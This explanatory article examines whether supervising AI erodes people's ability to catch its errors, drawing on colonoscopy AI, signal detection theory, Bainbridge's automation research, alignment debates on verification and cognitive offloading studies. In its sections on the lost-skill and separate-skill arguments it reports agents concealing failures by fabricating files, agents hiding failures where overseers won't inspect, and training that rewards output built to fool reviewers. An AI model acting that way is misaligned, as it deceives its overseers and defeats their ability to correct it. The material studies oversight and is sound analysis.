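# Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to catch its errors?

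## What supervising an AI system involves and how error detection is measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch, review or approve what an AI system does and step in when it is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Oversight depends on the person being able to tell when the system is wrong. An old worry about automation is that working alongside the system weakens that ability, because people stop practicing the task themselves.

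Colonoscopy is a good example of supervising an AI system. The doctor threads a thin tube with a camera through the patient's colon and watches the video for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*, from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes GI Genius, a device that analyzes the same video. It draws a green square around anything its software classes as a possible lesion and plays a short, quiet sound. The doctor then looks more closely and decides whether to ignore, sample or remove the spot. In the Italian trial behind the device's authorization, doctors who used it found a confirmed adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer in 55.1% of patients, compared with 42.0% for doctors without it.

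The device marks bubbles, feces and folds of the bowel wall as polyps, and it sometimes leaves a real polyp unmarked. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites video studies that counted 26 to 27 false marks per procedure, most lasting under half a second. In one of those studies, doctors dismissed about 94% on sight. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a mark. Clinical trials reported fewer than one per procedure, while *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* lists a frame-by-frame analysis that found about 101. A doctor can dismiss a false mark by judging one outlined spot, but to catch a missed polyp she has to search the whole bowel wall, as she would without the device.

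### Monitoring, review and approval

Supervisory jobs differ in what they require. A pilot using autopilot monitors a continuous process for hours, seldom has to intervene, and may then have to do a great deal within seconds. A radiologist reading an AI-written report, or a programmer reading AI-written code, reviews finished output. The output doesn't change during the review, and the reviewer can redo part of the work to check it if the employer allows the time. Long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with.

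The newest form of supervision is approving an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as editing files or running commands, and that may stop to ask permission. The person has to judge an action before there is a result to inspect. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the approver has to foresee consequences, follow a plan across many steps and remember what the agent has already done, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as relying on the agent's stated plan to predict what it will do.

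Real jobs mix these forms. The colonoscopist monitors a live video and reviews marks on it, and she both uses the device and oversees it. Other people may supervise the same system from further away. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from the work of developers, who watch for a slow decline in the system's accuracy, and compliance officers, who enforce rules and contracts. Developers and compliance officers often work from aggregate data and can see patterns that no one reading case by case would notice. The worry about lost skill applies most directly to the person checking individual outputs.

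The supervisor's goal also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where the person takes over the task when the system fails, from error detection, where the person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it. They add a more demanding goal, synergy, in which person and system together do better than either alone. Handover requires the skill of doing the task, so a pilot who can no longer fly well by hand is a poor backup for an autopilot. Error detection, in the narrow sense of noticing that something is wrong, may require less, because it is separate from diagnosing the fault and correcting it. A reader can sense that a translated sentence is off without knowing the source language well enough to fix it. Evidence that people do a task worse after automation therefore does not show that they notice the automation's errors less often.

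### What has to be true for the worry to hold

Mitchell and colleagues summarize the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the phrase combines three claims, each of which could be false.

Reliance on the system has to reduce unaided performance, meaning how well the person does the task without the AI. This is the most studied of the three claims, but it is still unresolved, even in the case above. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which unassisted detection fell after AI came into routine use, whereas *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such change.

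Losing an ability weakens error detection only if detection depends on that ability. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that AI is usually supervised by either subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. If oversight training works without subject expertise, a supervisor could lose much of the underlying skill and still catch most errors. Some signs of error, such as a low confidence score or a broken formatting rule, take little subject knowledge to spot, but others, such as a polyp that the AI has not marked with a square, seem to require full subject knowledge.

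Finally, the decline has to appear in real supervision. A decline measured in a laboratory might make no difference at work if a colleague rechecks every case, or if the supervisor never had the time or authority to object. Even a real decline could matter less than improvements in the system, since the number of missed errors depends on how many the system makes as well as on how many the person catches.

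### Losing a skill and failing to use it

Lost skill is only one possible reason a supervisor misses an error. Researchers use five terms for the main possibilities, which people often confuse in everyday discussion.

| Term | What happens | Cause | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A person loses a skill they once had | Lack of practice | Months or years, depending on the skill |
| Failure to acquire skill | A person never learns the skill | A tool does the work during training | The length of the training |
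| Automation complacency | A person checks the system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant | Attention goes to other tasks, often after a run of good performance by the system | Within a working session |
| Automation bias | A person follows wrong advice, or fails to act because no warning came | The advice takes the place of the person's own look at the evidence | At once, in a single decision |
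| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare events falls as a watch goes on | Long, unbroken attention to a display where little happens | Minutes to hours |

Complacency and automation bias can affect people whose skills are intact. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found both problems in experts and novices. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias led people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) and to miss what the system failed to flag (errors of omission), and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review attributed complacency and automation bias to overlapping attention processes.

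Switching the AI off is a rough way to tell these effects apart. Deskilling should still be visible, because the person must now rely on their remaining skill. Complacency and automation bias should mostly disappear, since there is no system left to trust. Vigilance decrement can occur with or without AI (Norman Mackworth began its systematic study during the Second World War), but it builds up over a single monitoring session and eases with rest.

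Failure to acquire a skill is harder to detect than losing it. A trainee who has used the tool since the first day has no earlier, better performance on record, so a before-and-after comparison won't reveal the problem. Researchers have to compare that trainee with others who learned without the tool. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern about people who use agents for work they have never mastered.

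The five can also reinforce one another. Someone whose skill has faded has good reason to trust their own judgment less, so they may defer to the system more.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

The share of errors a supervisor catches is not enough to judge her performance, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch them all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, also accounts for objections to correct outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

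The "signal" here is a wrong output. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit and letting it through is a miss. Objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate is hits divided by all wrong outputs, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all correct outputs. (The terms can confuse in the colonoscopy case. A green square on a bubble is the device's false alarm, but for the doctor it is an error to detect, and she scores a hit by dismissing it.)

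The theory supposes that each output gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look odd, so the picture is of two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime," is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

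The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A d′ of zero means the person objects to correct outputs as often as to wrong ones.

The response criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before objecting. Lowering it increases both hits and false alarms. The adjustable cutoff in polyp-detection software works the same way. In one algorithm that Hsieh and colleagues cite, a cutoff of 10% confidence gave 94% sensitivity to polyps and false marks on 7.8% of video frames. Raising the cutoff to 30% reduced sensitivity to 88% and false marks to 2.7% of frames, without changing how well the algorithm could recognize polyps.

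Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. She catches 80% of the errors and objects to 5% of the correct outputs. She therefore catches 16 errors, misses 4 and raises 49 false alarms (5% of 980). Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49 when calculated from the unrounded values. If her hit rate later falls to 60%, she catches 12 errors and misses 8, twice as many as before. The table shows three ways her hit rate could have fallen to that level.

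| Situation | Errors missed | False alarms | d′ | Share of all 1,000 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 49 | 2.49 | 94.7% |
| She tells wrong from right less well | 8 | 49 | 1.90 | 94.3% |
| She is more reluctant to object | 8 | about 13 | 2.49 | about 98% |
| She skips a quarter of the outputs | 8 | about 37 | 2.03 | about 95.5% |

If her false-alarm rate is still 5%, her sensitivity has dropped to about 1.90, which would suggest she has lost skill. If the rate has fallen to about 1.3%, her sensitivity has not changed, and she wants more evidence before reporting an error. More practice at the task wouldn't fix that. It would make more sense to find out how her workplace treats people who raise objections.

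The last row shows that d′ can fall without any loss of skill. A supervisor who approves every fourth output unread, and judges the rest as well as ever, also ends up at 60% hits, and her measured d′ falls to about 2.03. A drop in d′ is therefore consistent with deskilling but does not establish it. That would take a separate test of unaided performance, or a record of what she looked at.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. As the supervisor grows more reluctant to flag outputs, her misses double, yet her accuracy rises from 94.7% to about 98% because she raises far fewer false alarms. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would also score 98%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, which tends to report accuracy and agreement with the AI and so cannot show whether a design has shifted the threshold people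 apply to evidence.

Reluctance is sometimes justified, though. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who accept or reject AI advice and finds that when the AI is more accurate than the person, a general readiness to accept its advice improves accuracy. In the example, the reluctant supervisor avoids about 36 false alarms but misses 4 more errors, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. It would not be worthwhile if the missed error were a cancer and the false alarm led to a second look at a fold of tissue.

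These measures have practical limits that affect nearly every study using them. Many papers report the criterion as c, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. For the reluctant supervisor, c rises from 0.40 to 0.99, but it also rises to 0.70 for the one who has only lost sensitivity, because the midpoint moves when the curves draw together. A higher c is therefore weak evidence of reluctance unless one also looks at the false alarms. The formula for d′ assumes bell curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′ instead, which does not assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

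When an AI system rarely makes errors, it is hard to collect enough of them to measure detection well. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors in one batch and 12 of 20 in another, the difference could be due to chance. To detect a drop from 80% to 60% reliably, a researcher would need roughly 80 wrong outputs in each condition, which means about 4,000 outputs per condition at an error rate of 2%. Planting errors more often reduces the number of outputs needed, but participants who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than a supervisor who sees one a week.

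Measuring error detection also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that identifying unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. In colonoscopy, a polyp that both the doctor and the device miss is not recorded. Researchers there usually measure the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This share reflects hits but not false alarms, so a fall in it could come from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

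## Three answers and the arguments for them

People who study supervision explain missed errors in three main ways. The lost-skill answer is that supervisors lose the skill they need because the AI system takes over the work that kept them in practice. The separate-skill answer is that checking is a skill of its own, which a person can keep or learn without doing the task. The inattention answer is that supervisors know enough to catch the errors but stop looking closely, and that this happens to highly skilled people too. The first answer would lead an employer to schedule regular work without the AI, the second to train people in how to check, and the third to change workload and alarms.

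### Supervisors lose the skill they need

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic lost-skill argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. She argued that automating a plant can make the problems with its human operators worse. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable, she wrote, automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators usually end up monitoring the automatic system and, when it isn't working, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

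Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects, so the process swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after monitoring for a long time, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like an inexperienced one. Faults also become harder to detect, because an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a broken system or from his own misjudged adjustment.

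Knowledge fades as well. Operators can work out a response to an unusual fault only if they understand how the plant behaves, and people recall that kind of knowledge efficiently only when they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. She didn't think classroom teaching could replace experience, because people learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens.

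The operator then needs these faded abilities in the hardest cases, because he takes over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. He should have more skill than average and less to do at that point, but the reverse is probably true. The machine now handles the easy cases that would have given him practice.

Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had spent years controlling plants by hand. Bainbridge ended her argument by reporting a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills," which later operators could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore run well for years on experience it no longer gives anyone. If she was right, the good record of the first generation of supervisors is weak evidence of how the second will do. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step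 in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument is based on other people's studies, and two of its points don't depend on fading skill. The first is that an operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't know what the process has been doing, however skilled he is. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this. The second is that a computer can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more precise criteria. An operator can't check such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and more practice wouldn't change that. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, it is unclear why a human should decide which of its decisions to accept.

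Forty-two years later, Anthropic (2025) made the same argument in a study of its own staff, calling the problem a "paradox of supervision." Using its AI system Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. Unlike a plant operator, who had to be able to take over, a programmer may never need to write code by hand again. One employee said weaker skills would matter mainly for using AI safely, and less for working without it. On this view, the main reason to worry about losing coding skills is that programmers need them to catch the AI's errors.

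*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, extends the argument to other professions. It suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts will at some point lose the feel for strategic omissions that comes from drafting hundreds of contracts. It concludes that a more capable AI can weaken oversight because it takes over more of the work that gives people practice. Weaker oversight doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach the client. If the AI makes half as many errors while the share the lawyer misses rises from 20% to 30%, a quarter fewer errors get through.

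Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired or out-of-practice overseer may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If developers count that approval as success, training will favor agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which give the next overseer less information to judge by. This can happen without developers intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not document a case. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

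Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations can be wrong, that users seldom engage with every detail, and that understanding an explanation draws on abilities that AI use degrades. This last point assumes that AI use degrades people's abilities, which is what the lost-skill argument has to prove. Someone who doubted that deskilling happens could still accept the other points.

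Another objection is that people won't need to oversee AI once developers have aligned it, or made it reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers align these systems using user preferences, and users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident output even when it makes them less skeptical. A company that trained on the preferences of weakened overseers would reward output that weakens them further. This reply is only as strong as the evidence that overseers do weaken.

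### Supervising is a separate skill

The separate-skill answer starts from cases where judging is easier than doing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check once finished. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, though checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The checker only has to multiply and doesn't need to know anything about factoring. Cook concludes that unreliable AI is acceptable for tasks where checking is far easier than producing.

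Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* makes a much broader claim, that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Leike was defending OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do research on AI alignment and have people judge the results. Sports fans, for example, can tell who is winning and admire a good play without being able to make it. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers judge their staff's work in far less time than the work takes.

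His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, roughly the usual share at NeurIPS, they would agree 62.5% of the time by choosing at random. At 77% agreement, each committee would still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since both committees can miss the same flaw.

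Leike's examples show that checking work takes less time than producing it. He was not writing about deskilling, and using his examples to argue against it would also require showing that people can still check work after they stop doing it themselves. The NeurIPS example doesn't show this, because the reviewers are mostly researchers who write papers themselves. Factoring is a better example because the check uses a different and much simpler operation. Someone supervising AI is in a similar position if she has a test that settles whether the work is correct, such as running a program on cases with known answers, but not if her only check is to ask how she would have done the work herself.

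Leike also lists exceptions. Most people find it easier to write their signature than to judge whether a squiggle is their signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check whether a pill contains what the label promises without expensive lab equipment, and many poor products are on the market. He is also unsure how much easier evaluation is when reviewers can't test the output. A reviewer who fears that some code contains a hidden attack can't safely run it. Leike suggests that rewriting the code might then be easier than finding the flaw, in which case the reviewer would need to know how to write it herself, a skill that is optional according to the separate-skill answer.

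Leike's plan needs the principle to hold only for certain kinds of work, so the exceptions don't refute him. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recorded talk, he claims that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. His critics doubt even this narrower claim. In the discussion of one of his earlier essays, *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that a system trained to produce work that looks good to reviewers will also learn to produce work that fools them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people or machines optimize for it.

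Another commenter illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible research proposals would convince a reviewer, but only 2^100 of them would work. A system that picked a convincing proposal at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking one that works. A defender of Leike's position replied that the same calculation would apply to human researchers, and would wrongly imply that almost none of their convincing proposals work. A critic could answer that people mostly make honest mistakes, which nobody has selected for being hard to notice, whereas training an AI system on reviewers' approval may select for mistakes that reviewers miss. Supervisors could then catch fewer errors even if their skills had not changed.

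John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that checking work is easier than producing it, and he thinks this explains much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if checking were generally easy, delegation would be viable "in some deep, general sense." One counterexample comes from mathematics. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking is easier for problems like Sudoku, but people may overestimate how typical those problems are because they are the ones people like to set and delegate.

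A practical reply to Turing's result is that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible output, and she can send back anything she can't follow. That works for output that looks confusing, but not for output that looks fine and is wrong, which is the main concern when people supervise AI. The two sides are closer to agreeing that confirming a reported bug is much easier than establishing that a program has no serious bugs. A programmer can usually confirm a bug quickly once someone describes it and points to the line that contains it, but to rule out serious bugs she has to look everywhere.

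The ease of checking also differs between fields. Participants in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* broadly agreed that in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, recognizing a good answer is much easier than finding one. One of them attributed this to those fields' precise definitions. The difference is smaller where quality depends on complicated judgments. If that is right, a supervisor could safely lose more skill in some jobs than in others.

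People's ability to detect errors might also last because they can often recognize things they can't recall, such as a face whose name they've forgotten or a word in a language they studied at school. A programmer might likewise forget how to write a routine and still see that one is wrong. This directly challenges Bainbridge, who was mostly concerned with whether operators could recall enough knowledge to invent a response. But recognition doesn't help with omissions. To notice that a clause is missing from a contract, a lawyer has to remember that it should be there.

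Some people think employers can train supervisors to check an AI's work without first making them good at the task. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a layer separate from the task, with its own staff, technology and organization. They say oversight does not happen on its own, so employers must assign and train people to do it. In one of the paper's examples, radiologists or emergency doctors use an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy.

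The example of the safety officer supports the separate-skill answer, since that job doesn't require reading scans. The senior radiologist fits that answer less well, because someone in that role presumably learned to judge diagnoses by making them, and the hospital will eventually need a successor. Treating oversight as a separate job doesn't settle how much the overseer has to know about the task.

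Bainbridge also saw a limit to training. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach people to recognize some faults, if the fault is visible in a still picture and the operator can safely wait for the panel to settle. But this training does not prepare people for unfamiliar faults or teach them what to do next. The separate-skill answer is only about noticing errors, so unfamiliar faults are the bigger problem for it.

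A more radical version of the separate-skill answer is that nobody should judge a supervisor by what she can do alone. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a notebook or computer can become part of a person's thinking if the person relies on it steadily enough. On that reasoning, a test should cover the supervisor together with her tools, which may include another AI system that looks for errors. Leike reports that, on a task that wasn't hard for people, AI-written critiques helped them find 50% more flaws than they would have unassisted. He expects assisted people to keep an advantage over AI systems of similar ability as long as evaluation stays easier than generation.

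Bainbridge had already identified a difficulty with assessing people together with their tools. She thought plants needed automatic alarms because people can't watch for rare faults, but someone still has to notice when the alarms aren't working. A tool that checks an AI's output raises the same problem, especially if both systems tend to miss the same errors. She also worried about operators who grow used to computer displays and then lose them in an emergency. Assessing people with their tools may therefore be right for ordinary conditions but misleading about how they will cope when the tools fail.

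Programmers sometimes compare the loss of coding skill to earlier changes in their profession. They once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most of them stopped when newer languages did it automatically. Some Anthropic staff see AI-written code as the next such change, and one said that fading skills "could come back if they ever needed to." The comparison holds if programmers come to trust AI output as they trust a compiler, the program that translates their code into machine instructions and whose output they rarely inspect. It is little reassurance while they still have to read the AI's code for mistakes.

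### Skilled supervisors stop paying attention

People who blame inattention start from the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that experts become complacent too, which lost skill alone can't explain. If inattention causes most misses, an employer could maintain everyone's skills and see little improvement.

A reviewer can become inattentive without being lazy. Suppose she takes two minutes to check each output. If 2% of outputs are wrong, she does 100 minutes of checking for every wrong output. If developers cut the error rate to 0.2%, she does 1,000 minutes, which is more than two working days. A sensible person with other things to do will check less closely, and on most days nothing bad will happen. Some of that reduction is justified, since a more reliable system needs less checking. But she gets little feedback when she has cut back too far.

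Bainbridge made a similar case about industrial plants, using research on watchkeeping. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also won't watch a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. These problems arise whether or not the operator could still run the plant by hand.

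Seeing the system's answer can also change how a person thinks about the case. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also draw on the theory that people reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. Routine approvals encourage quick reasoning, and people don't easily switch to slow reasoning partway through a task. An expert could therefore read a faulty plan and approve it despite knowing enough to reject it. The World Economic Forum article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had an error rate of around 55%, even though they had access to the information they needed to catch the fault.

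The inattention answer also has a weakness. Experts fail too, but they might still fail less often than novices, so their failures don't show how much skill matters. An experiment that lasts a few hours also can't show what ten years without practice would do to them. Skill can make checking easier, too. A fluent programmer may see at a glance what a rusty one has to work out line by line, so the rusty one has more reason to skip the check. Some of what looks like inattention could therefore be an effect of lost skill.

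### Where the answers fit together

All three answers can be partly right. To catch an error, a supervisor has to examine the output, recognize that it is wrong and report it:

share caught = share examined × share recognized when examined × share reported when recognized

Inattention mainly lowers the share of outputs examined, and lost skill lowers the share of errors recognized. The supervisor in the earlier example approves a quarter of the outputs unread. She recognizes 80% of the errors in the outputs she reads and reports all of those, so she catches 60% of all errors. Perfect skill would only raise that to 75%. Another supervisor might read every output and also catch 60%, because she recognizes only 60% of the errors. She could catch more only by recognizing more of what she reads as wrong.

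Several writers hold more than one of these views. Bainbridge argued for both lost skill and inattention, as do Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend training people in what errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. That training makes sense only if checking is at least partly a separate skill that people can learn. The causes can also build on each other. A reviewer who skims gets little practice from reviewing, so after years of inattention she could lose the skill as well.

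The lost-skill and separate-skill answers conflict over whether people must keep doing a task to catch errors in it. A researcher could investigate this by telling supervisors that a particular output contains an error and asking them to find it. If inattention was the problem, most of them should succeed. If they have lost the skill, many will still fail. If checking is a separate skill, success should depend on how much they have practiced checking, and people who no longer do the task should find the error about as often as people who still do it.

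Errors are also easier to catch when they are announced by a signal, such as an alarm, a crash or a low confidence score, than when they are unannounced and look like normal output. Bainbridge noted that sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to identify, but that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control the process. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Errors in AI-generated text and code are often hard to notice because they can be as fluent as everything around them.

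The table shows what to expect if each answer were the whole explanation. All three are consistent with people missing some errors they weren't warned about, so such misses alone can't settle the question. The answers differ more clearly in the rows on experts and practice.

| | Lost skill | Separate skill | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Detection declines over months or years without practice, along with unaided performance | Detection lasts even if unaided performance declines, provided they keep checking | They miss errors while fully skilled, sometimes within one session, but find them when told where to look |
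| Novices | Those who learn with the AI doing the work never become good at detection | They can learn to detect errors without mastering the task | They miss errors as experts do, and mastering the task doesn't solve the problem |
| Announced errors | Supervisors notice the signal but struggle to judge whether it is right | Anyone who has learned what the signals mean can catch them | Supervisors catch most of them, unless frequent false alarms teach them to ignore the signal |
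| Unannounced errors | Misses increase as skill fades, especially when something is missing from the output | Supervisors catch the kinds they have trained for or have tools to find, and miss unfamiliar kinds | Supervisors miss many, especially when they are busy or the system has worked well for a long time |
| Effect of practice | Doing the task without AI restores detection | Practice at checking helps, and doing the task without AI adds little | Practice of either kind helps little, while a lighter workload helps more |

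## What memory, navigation and calculation aids do to unaided ability

The worry that AI weakens oversight starts with the claim that relying on a system makes people worse at doing the task without it. Researchers had tested this claim on calculators, satellite navigation and search engines well before AI chatbots came into wide use. Popular accounts of their work often confuse losing a skill (deskilling) or failing to acquire one with a third finding, that people never stored some information.

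Someone who can't recite a friend's phone number because it's saved in their phone can still memorize a number as well as ever. By contrast, a child who always uses a calculator may never learn long division, and a taxi driver who relies on GPS may lose her knowledge of the city.

### Why people hand work to an aid

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to change a task so that it takes less mental effort. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. They explain people's decisions to offload in terms of metacognition, meaning people's judgments about their own thinking. A person weighs the effort of remembering something, and her confidence that she will remember it, against the effort of using the aid.

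Sam Gilbert and colleagues (2020) tested how well people choose between memory and reminders. Participants moved numbered circles around a screen and had to remember which ones needed special treatment. They could rely on memory for full points or set reminders for fewer points. If each remembered item earns 10 points unaided, someone who remembers 55% of them averages 5.5 points per item. If she remembers every item with reminders, she should use them when they earn 6 points per item but not when they earn 5. Participants chose reminders more often than this calculation justified.

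Confidence affected how much participants relied on reminders, even when it didn't reflect their ability. Some participants received encouraging comments on their practice trials, while others who had done equally well received discouraging ones. The encouraged participants felt more confident and relied less on reminders, though they were no more accurate. A person might therefore stop practicing a skill because she underrates herself, before she has lost any of it.

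Other experiments give the theory mixed support. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants saved the hardest items, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they later used what they had saved. But *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) found that neither people who underrated their memory nor people with a low working-memory capacity (the amount they can keep in mind at once) offloaded more often. Confidence seems to matter in some tasks, but it does not reliably predict who will rely on an aid most.

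### Facts left to a computer

The best-known evidence that computers change what people remember comes from four experiments that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. In one of them, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others that it would erase them. Participants who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them, whether or not the researchers had asked them to try to remember.

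In another of the experiments, participants expected the computer to save each statement in a particular folder. According to Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, they remembered the folders better than the statements. The common claim that people now remember where to find things instead of the things themselves comes from this result. But the folder test was easier, because participants got a cue to each statement's wording before naming its folder, whereas they had to recall the statements without help.

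The experiment that failed to replicate tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet, and didn't measure memory for facts. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether a word appeared in red or blue while keeping a six-digit number in mind. After hard questions, they responded more slowly to words such as "Google" than to unrelated words, which suggested that they were already thinking about the internet.

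Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated this experiment with 234 participants and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and had given participants a new number to remember only once per block of words. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, repeated the experiment with both points corrected. After hard questions, his participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. The results from the 89 people he analyzed were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

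That failure provides little evidence about the recall experiments, because the replication project never tested them. Camerer and colleagues' rule was to repeat the first study in each paper that reported a significant effect. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, did test recall and confirmed that people remember deleted information better than saved information, but only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared.

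Forgetting saved material can also help people learn something else. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, Storm and Stone (2015) found that people who studied two files in turn remembered the second better if they had saved the first. Stone and Storm describe the procedure in an earlier manuscript on this research, *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*. Twenty students studied a list of ten nouns for 20 seconds, then either saved the file or closed it without saving, knowing they would see the list again only if it had been saved. They then studied a second list, counted backwards by threes for 20 seconds and recalled the second list. They recalled 43% of it after saving the first list and 33% after not saving.

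Two further experiments in the manuscript suggest why. In one, some students saved their files to a folder that gave an error message when they tried to reopen a file. These students recalled 35% of the second list whether or not they had saved the first, while students with a working folder again did better after saving (39% against 30%). In the other experiment, saving made no difference when the first list had only two words. Stone and Storm compare saving to an instruction to forget. Psychologists have long known that such an instruction can improve memory for whatever a person studies next. People seem to stop keeping material in mind when there is a lot of it and they trust the computer to store it.

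These memory effects don't require a computer. The British Psychological Society noted that Sparrow's experiments did not involve the internet and that writing the statements in a notebook might have had the same effect. *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018) repeated the Storm and Stone experiment with 50 students, using printed lists, a cardboard folder and a paper shredder. Students recalled 3.89 of the ten words on the second list after putting the first in the folder, and 3.29 after shredding it. The effect was smaller than on a computer (about 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 to 0.93), but effects often shrink when researchers repeat a small study with more people.

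Paying attention can prevent some of the loss. In a study by Linda Henkel (2014), museum visitors remembered less about objects they photographed than about objects they only looked at. The difference disappeared when she asked them to zoom in on part of the object before taking the picture. Visitors used a camera whether or not they zoomed in, so the memory loss probably came from how they looked at the object.

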